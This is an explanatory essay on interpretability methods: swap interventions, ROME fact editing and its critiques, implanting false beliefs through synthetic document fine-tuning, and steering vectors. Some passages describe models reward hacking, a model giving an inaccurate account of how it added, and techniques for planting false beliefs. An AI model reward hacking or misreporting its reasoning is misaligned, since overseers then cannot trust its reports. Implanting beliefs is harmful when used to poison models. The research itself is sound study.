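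Researchers who use only linear maps can miss information, because some networks store it in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's place in the sequence by the size of a number. A linear map would miss this. They knew of no non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model, so the restriction to linear maps may be reasonable there, but it remains an assumption.

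### A carried digit that the model may not use

Linear maps can go wrong too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Parasite Features* with an imaginary language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but feeds into nothing, so it plays no part in choosing the verb.

Suppose this neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", while the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for both, where negative means singular. A researcher runs the model on "the man" and swaps in the activation from "the woman" along a line halfway between the two directions. The neuron's values for the two phrases differ by 6, and the swap splits this difference equally, adding 3 to both the neuron's value and the verb value. The verb value rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes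 "the man are". The intervention was fat-handed, in the sense used earlier, because the researcher's choice of line made it change the verb value directly. The result could therefore wrongly suggest that the model uses the subject's sex to choose the verb.

The same thing can happen with a plausible feature. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one, and a respected benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models do too. Sutter and colleagues searched for the carried digit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The feature they found passed the intervention test, since replacing "carry" with "no carry" tended to change the answer from 91 to 81, as it should.

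Other evidence suggests that Llama doesn't use what the researchers found. Within the part of the activations that the map picked out, one direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, but a direction at right angles to it changed the answer. With a similar map, they could also make the presence of a carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense in an algorithm for addition. When they removed this part of the activations, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated.

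Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add differently. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the total as near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit is 5. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one.

Researchers had argued about a similar problem before. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and called the result an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may also contain components that later layers ignore, so exploiting these does not make a finding false. Geiger co-wrote both papers. *Parasite Features* takes a middle position, that the fault lies in joining two directions that the model keeps separate. Deciding whether the model keeps them separate requires knowing more about it than that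 the swap succeeded.

### Unstated assumptions

A successful swap supports a claim about mechanism only if certain assumptions hold, for example that the change did not act through a second pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers state such assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of an intervention's effect, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so with reservations. The other two distinguished measures of success from support for a causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

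Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. The coders again found no section on assumptions, and depending on how their disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 papers offered a measure of success in place of assumptions. This larger audit is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit covered the main text, but one person did all the coding, and the ten papers were not a random sample.

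Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test or at least question each one, and explain what would change if it were false. The first objection they consider is that some researchers see the field as engineering. They reply that these researchers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. The second is that formal rules are premature, and they answer that they only ask authors to state what their experiments already assume. They take the third objection, that authors would paste in standard paragraphs, more seriously, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a specific result could show to be false.

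## Editing a stored fact in a language model

A good language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so something in its weights must link the Space Needle to Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the model that holds such facts, then changed the model's weights to make it give a different answer. The edits worked very well, and the team took this as evidence for its account of where the model stores facts. Other researchers later tested that account separately from the edits.

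### Corrupting a prompt and restoring it piece by piece

Meng's team mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each layer combines attention with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position in the text separately. The team's method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" as these enter the model. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
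3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but overwrite the activations at one position and one layer with those from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, those activations carry information that helps the model recall the fact.

They repeated the third run for different positions and layers, using 1,000 facts. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that position recovered up to 6.6, compared with 1.6 for attention.

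A further test supported the role of the MLPs. The researchers restored activations in a low layer but kept the later MLP outputs at that position as they were in the corrupted run. The restoration lost its effect, so it must have worked through those MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way did not remove the effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

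### Rewriting one matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. W multiplies a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject of a fact. The result is another list v, the value, which represents the information the model stores about that subject. An edit takes three steps.

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the numbers that reach W at the last piece of the name, and average them to get k\*.
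2. **Find the value.** A computer search finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that position. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
3. **Change the matrix.** The researchers replace W with

   W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

   where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the other keys as little as possible.

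A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1), and C makes no difference. Each value has three numbers, which stand for Seattle, Rome and Paris. Before the edit, W gives (1, 0, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1, 0) for the Colosseum. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, W gives (0, 0, 1) for the Space Needle and still gives (0, 1, 0) for the Colosseum. But suppose another Seattle landmark has the key (0.8, 0.6). Because this key overlaps with the Space Needle's, the edit also changes the landmark's value from (0.8, 0.6, 0), which favours Seattle, to (0, 0.6, 0.8), which favours Paris.

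Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they compiled for the purpose. This table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | New answer more likely than the true one | The same, for paraphrases | True answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
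| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

In 2022 this was an impressive result. Fine-tuning either spread the change to similar subjects or failed on paraphrases, and ROME mostly avoided both problems. After an edit that placed Pierre Curie in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. However, the scores only show which of two answers is more likely. The new answer's probability was higher than the true one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompts, but by 63 on paraphrases.

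Edits also worked best at the last piece of the subject's name and generalised best at the 18th layer, roughly the location that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues wrote that this suggested "an accurate understanding not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

### Editing layers that do not hold the fact

If an edit works by changing the place where the model stores a fact, it should work better at layers where tracing finds more of that fact. Meng's team had compared averages over many facts, which can hide differences between individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

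They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they took two measurements at nine of the model's 28 layers. The tracing effect is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring activations recovers. In their Space Needle example, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5. The rewrite score is the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves. An edit that raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98 would score 0.96/0.98, or 98 per cent.

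At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Rewrite scores averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from the weaker results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, to another way of locating facts, or to other editing methods.

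The high scores at nearly every layer are a problem for Meng's argument. If ROME can insert a fact at layer 1 or layer 25 almost as well as at layer 6, its success at layer 6 can't show that the model had stored the fact there.

Knowing where the model stores a fact might still help with other kinds of edit, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. For every kind of edit and every method they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. They designed this task to resemble causal tracing, and it has little practical use.

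They suggest a reason edits work in so many places. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. A large enough addition at one layer can override what several others contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Meng's account already included the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, so a defender could argue that successful edits elsewhere in the middle of the model are to be expected. But then an edit tests only whether a layer could store a fact, and tracing is the only evidence of where the model does store it. Hase and colleagues think tracing addresses a different question from editing, but they credit it with drawing attention to the last piece of the subject's name, where edits do work better.

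### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in more detail how an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. They begin with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three internal units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call the second unit dormant.

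Suppose someone runs the network on 3 and on 5, then tries to transfer the 5 into the first run by swapping activations along the line halfway between the first two units. The units start at (3, 0, 3). The runs differ by 2 in the first unit, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the first two units. The units become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The swap has not changed the third unit, even though the output makes it look as if the swap has found where the network stores x.

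Looking for unusually large changes in the activations would not reveal the mistake, because a swap of this kind never changes them by more than the natural difference between the two runs (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). Here the change has length 1.4 and the natural difference has length 2.8.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. If Mary and John go shopping and John gives something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. An automated search found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to record the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order cut the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7 per cent.

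Two checks exposed the problem. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. When they swapped all of the MLP's activations, the preference for "Mary" grew by 8 per cent. By contrast, a direction they found in the residual stream passed similar checks, with effects of 141, 128 and 124 per cent, where any effect above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

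They then found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one of them could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but such effects disappeared under the same two checks.

ROME's rank-one edit works much as changing activations along a single direction does. Both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, in proportion to how closely the MLP's activations match a particular direction. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations in this way. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This explanation has less direct support at layer 18, just below the range, where Meng's edits generalised best.

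Makelov and colleagues do not count the new pathway as a fault in the edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success does not show that the edited layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose objection about components that later layers ignore came up earlier, also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024). Makelov and colleagues concede that in the tiny network, the label "illusion" depends on the choice of units. In rotated coordinates, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries x. But they argue that in a real model, attention and MLPs do different jobs, so a description that mixes them would be a worse explanation.

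Wu's objections apply to conclusions drawn from swapping activations. They don't restore the argument that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds, since Hase and colleagues had shown that edits work at many layers without swapping activations along any direction.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Changing the Space Needle's city to Paris in a language model should also change its country to France. Roi Cohen and colleagues call such further changes ripple effects, and built a test for them, RippleEdits. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), they report that prominent editing methods often fail to make these changes. They also note that the test covers only a small fraction of the possible ripple effects and leaves out those more than two steps from the edited fact.

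Another test, MQuAKE, uses questions that need several facts in sequence. One such question would be "Which river runs through the city where the Space Needle stands?" After the edit, the answer should be the Seine. Makelov and colleagues cite both tests as evidence that editing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it.

The way ROME works explains some of these failures. The edit responds to the key for "Space Needle", so a question that begins with Paris and asks for its landmarks produces a different key and may not trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limit, having found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

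Other researchers have looked inside the model for the cause of ripple effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares them with how similar the facts' gradients are, where a fact's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If either is right, an edit will spread to facts that the model represents similarly, which need not be the facts that logically follow from the edit.

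Many edits in a row can do wider damage, because small disturbances to other keys add up. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites work reporting that editing harms models' general abilities. Researchers now often test for such harm. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares models on four unrelated tasks before and after editing, and *KLOD* (2026) uses five tests, including mathematics and translation.

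Several recent methods try to limit the damage by restricting how the weights can change. AlphaEdit (2025) and LOKI (2026) confine each update to the null space of what they want to protect, which is the set of directions that the protected keys do not use. In the tiny memory above, each key has only two numbers, so protecting one landmark leaves a single direction for edits and protecting two different ones leaves none. A real matrix has thousands of directions, but they can still run out.

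Null-space methods, like Meng's, treat a weight matrix as a map from keys to values. That description fits any weight matrix and doesn't show which layer stores a given fact. If these methods make editing more reliable, they do so by protecting other outputs, which doesn't require a better account of storage. Some users don't try to find where a fact is stored at all. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without causal tracing, although that default probably comes from Meng's averages.

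The usual scores also make it hard to tell how reliable the new methods are. *KLOD* follows a common practice of scoring each piece of an answer after supplying the correct pieces before it. Suppose the edited model gets the first of four pieces wrong but, with this help, gets the other three right. It scores 75 per cent, although without the help it would start with the wrong piece and might never produce the rest.

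### Implanting a belief with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard by asking how much an edited model treats a false fact like the facts it learned in its original training. They called this belief depth. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact the way they represent true facts.

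They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method changes the weights without relying on any theory of where the model stores facts, so it serves as a baseline for AlphaEdit.

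One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether the answers fitted the false fact or the true one. Models that were given the prompt or trained on the documents usually applied the false facts in these tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without changing the others to match.

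The researchers then told the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, and AlphaEdit also did badly. The models trained on documents mostly kept to the fact, and some argued back. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason at length, more reasoning made almost no difference.

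The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes single links such as the one between France and Paris. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant detailed stories, so they had to break each story into many short claims. These lost the context that connected them, and longer claims gave AlphaEdit noisier keys. Using more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

The variety of the training documents seems to matter more than the size of the weight change. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Document training still worked with rank-one updates, the same mathematical form as ROME's, if it ran for ten passes instead of one. These updates probably covered many matrices, whereas ROME changes only one.

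Document training also has limits. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but labelled it false when prompted to find errors in a text. Facts to which the original model assigned a low probability were usually harder to implant. The original model's probability of giving the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures. The researchers could therefore partly predict where the method would fail, but they couldn't say how the training changed the model's store of facts.

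The activations gave mixed evidence. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false facts as true, except the most implausible ones. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, looking for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting traces of the training, such as the many words for surprise in the invented documents. The training also made models bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Mixing in web pages reduced this but did not quite eliminate it.

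Document training normally has to be repeated for every new fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model on documents about many facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. The aim is to let a user implant a fact later by stating it in the prompt. This works better than prompting an ordinary model, but under repeated challenge the model abandons the belief more easily than it would after separate training on that fact.

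*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether an implanted belief changes what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how their training tasks are scored, can start to misbehave in other ways too. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. Earlier work had used a similar message in the prompt to stop reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, but training on the documents did not prevent this.

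## Steering a language model along concept directions

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought almost every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. When people asked what it physically was, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found a direction in the model's activations that became active when text or pictures were about the bridge, and they held it at several times its normal maximum. They did not retrain the model or put instructions about the bridge in a prompt.

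*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a milder case from the same research. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude answered "Walk." After the researchers amplified a direction for transport infrastructure, it answered "Walk across the bridge."

Steering leaves the weights alone, unlike the edits in the previous section, so researchers can switch it off. They have since used it in safety audits and to control the traits a model picks up during training. Some also treat it as evidence about what a direction means. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic turned directions up and down partly to check whether they had interpreted them correctly. For this check to work, a direction that makes the model talk about bridges should be the one the model uses to represent bridges.

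### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest steering vector is a difference between two averages. To steer sentiment, researchers run the model on positive and negative film reviews and record the activations h at one layer. They then compute

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it).

While the model generates text, they replace h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α pushes the text away from the concept.

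Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) for positive reviews and (1, 4) for negative ones. Then v = (4, −2), and steering with α = 0.5 changes activations of (2, 3) to (4, 2). If the second activation tracks the length of a review, and the positive reviews in the sample are shorter, this vector will also push the model towards short reviews. The calculation does not separate the concept from other differences between the two sets of texts.

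A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such sets. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, each with its own direction. Lindsey's team used features like these to study Claude. Another language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations or by fixing ("clamping") its level. Clamping is closer to the nail through the barometer's dial, because the feature's usual causes no longer set its level.

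Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature's label describes only when the feature is active, and does not depend on what happens when someone changes it. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled as coffee was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Anyone who had steered with this feature only in conversations about drinks could have concluded that the label was right, because steering would succeed there whether the feature tracked coffee or the spelling.

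### Averages that hide failures

Suppose researchers use a vector to steer a model towards honesty on ten prompts and score how much the honesty of each answer changes. Six scores rise by 1.0 and four fall by 0.5. The average change is (6 × 1.0 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = +0.4, the same as if all ten had risen by 0.4. Someone who needs the model to be honest on every prompt would much prefer a vector that raises all ten scores, but they can't tell the two vectors apart from a report that gives only the average.

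Steering vectors are often unreliable. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Even when the average effect was in the intended direction, steering had little effect on some prompts or the opposite effect. The vectors also worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to make them.

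Tan's team had found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked well on some sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality but not on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the model's activations, using 36 sets that included both kinds.

One predictor of reliable steering was how similar the training examples were in direction. Suppose each example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. In one data set, the activations of two such pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1). In another, they differ by (2, 6) and (2, −6). The steering vector is the average difference, which is (2, 0) in both data sets. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between each pair's difference and the steering vector, it is 0.89 in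 the first data set and 0.32 in the second, where the vector leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in either pair.

Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were further apart and overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

This is a modest gain in understanding. Haavelmo's driver could not tell from his table where it would fail, whereas a researcher who measures the agreement between examples has some warning before steering. But the warning applies only to a behaviour as a whole, and the two measures don't explain what the model does when it doesn't use a single direction.

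### Asking the model

Steering made Golden Gate Claude talk constantly about a bridge, but a prompt can make a model do the same. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with baselines such as prompting. They took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features and generated 144 labelled examples for each, half with the concept and half without. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights.

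Each method had to make a model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the question. For each concept and steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five others.

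They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. Here the measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are average results for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
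| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best at steering, and every form of fine-tuning beat every steering method on average. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close, and it was competitive with prompting only on the smaller model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while the difference between averages stayed at about 0.24.

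The gap between detection and steering matters more for the test of understanding. A probe could detect concepts almost as well as any other method, but pushing the model along the probe's direction had very little effect. When the researchers used their examples to choose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. Finding a direction that detects a concept was therefore not enough to find one that makes the model express it.

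Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* using two other measures. One was the intervention success rate, the share of outputs in which the intended change appears. The other was coherence, a rating of whether the text is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. They plotted the success rate against coherence to see how much the quality of the text fell as the success rate rose.

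Researchers tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, in reply to open-ended prompts. Their probes had distinguished texts with and without each topic with 100 per cent accuracy, but steering with those probes required large changes to the activations before the topic appeared. The best method that works inside the model was the logit lens, which treats activations in the middle of the model as if they came from the last layer. It succeeded about half the time while keeping coherence close to normal. Under autoencoder steering, one model mentioned yoga in a sentence that made no sense: "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." All the methods did worse than prompting.

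The logit lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction, the one that most directly raises the word's probability. Its success may therefore be better evidence of how a model outputs the word "coffee" than of how it represents coffee. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results of probes and steering vectors to accidental differences between the training texts, and the weaker results of sparse autoencoders to wrong labels. For instance, one feature labelled as coffee sometimes produced text about beans.

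### The case for sparse autoencoders

The low autoencoder scores on AxBench are partly due to the features' labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the features with better labels. On several sets of concepts, the features came close to the score that LoRA had on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. These results are more modest than the claim in the paper's title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

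The two studies chose their features differently. Wu's team sampled labels from the public list and used the feature each label belonged to. Jørgensen and Hansen started with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on the rest. After dropping rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

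AxBench therefore measured how well steering works when a user picks a feature by its published label, while the reply measured how well some of the best-matched features work. Both are worth measuring, but the reply's results don't help a user who wants to steer towards a concept that no feature matches well.

The tags were also simpler than AxBench's labels, which probably explains why prompting did better on them too. LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts, and it might have been higher on the simpler ones, so the near tie with LoRA is weak evidence that features can match fine-tuning.

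Other results in the reply are more convincing. When Jørgensen and Hansen scored only whether the concept appeared, the features did nearly as well as prompting on the same concepts. Features chosen by their procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so the gain did not come only from clearer wording. Leaving out the check on a feature's influence made little difference, and features chosen only for when they were active still tended to change the output as their labels predicted.

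That last result seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering. This may be because AxBench needed a feature for every concept, even when none fitted well, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the strongest matches.

Some technical differences probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features, whereas AxBench added their directions. Jørgensen and Hansen also used autoencoders with fewer features active at a time, but found that this had little effect. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench describes choosing it separately for each concept, so this can't explain the gap.

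Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing steering with prompting is unfair because the models were trained to follow instructions. The comparison would be unfair in a contest between methods of similar kinds, but it is the right one for judging what successful steering shows, since anyone can write a prompt without knowing what a layer is. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

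### What else steering changes

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured some of the damage by testing Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny", picks suitable autoencoder features and sets their levels. They asked two Llama models to answer 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, reasoning in each of 14 styles, and compared Auto Steer with putting the style in the prompt.

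Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did. On the 8-billion-weight model, it scored 3.34 out of 5 for style, against 2.98 for prompting and 2.78 for no request. But its accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for prompting, and coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5. On the 70-billion-weight model, accuracy was 73 per cent with Auto Steer and 87 per cent with prompting.

The damage varied greatly with the style. The smaller model got 61 per cent of the questions right when Auto Steer made it "concise", but 25 per cent when Auto Steer made it "educational", which is what guessing among four options would give. Some of this drop comes from answers too garbled to name an option, which the researchers counted as wrong.

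These interventions were fat-handed tests of whether the features represent a style, because they affected more than the style. A feature that stood only for humour should make the explanations funnier without making the model worse at chemistry. Sprejer and colleagues think the harm comes mainly from how steering changes the activations, since prompting for the same styles did no harm. They tested the steering levels that Auto Steer chose, and gentler steering might have done less harm.

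Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features and found little loss in performance on test questions while the steering strength stayed between −5 and 5 on their scale. Ronge and colleagues caution that this kind of test can't show that the features were working, since a setting may do no harm because it has almost no effect.

The style scores for individual answers also clustered at the two ends of the scale, with few near the average of 3.34, so steering usually either worked completely or failed completely.

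### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that worked every time without side effects might not be the direction the model uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and later layers make an answer sound honest in proportion to h₁ + h₂. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (−1, 3) raises that sum by 2, so all three vectors make the answer sound more honest by the same amount, even though (0, 2) is at right angles to (2, 0) and (−1, 3) points partly in the opposite direction to (2, 0).

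These vectors differ only by multiples of (1, −1), a change that raises one activation as much as it lowers the other. Later layers add the two activations together, so the score stays the same. Directions like this make up the null space. Adding any amount of such a direction to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect.

Suppose h₁ tracks whether the model reports what it has computed, and h₂ tracks how confident its tone is. Then (2, 0) makes the model more candid and (0, 2) only makes it sound more confident, but the honesty score is the same for both. A second score that depended on h₁ − h₂ would distinguish them, because the first vector would raise it by 2 and the second would lower it by 2. Measuring more of the output removes some of the ambiguity.

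Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that measuring every output of a model would still leave some ambiguity about the steering vector. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the activations changes the outputs by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of how much each output responds to each activation. If some nonzero direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this change the same, so infinitely many steering vectors fit the model's behaviour equally well.

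The argument is valid, but it is less clear how far it applies to real models. A model has far more outputs than activations in a layer, so nothing guarantees that any direction has exactly no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that many directions have very little effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. The approximation is good only for weak steering.

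They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model, using five traits such as politeness and truthfulness. When they added random directions at right angles to a steering vector, the measured trait usually changed very little. This is a fairly weak test because each random direction had a length of 1, and such a small random change spread across thousands of activations would probably do little whether or not the steering vector was unique.

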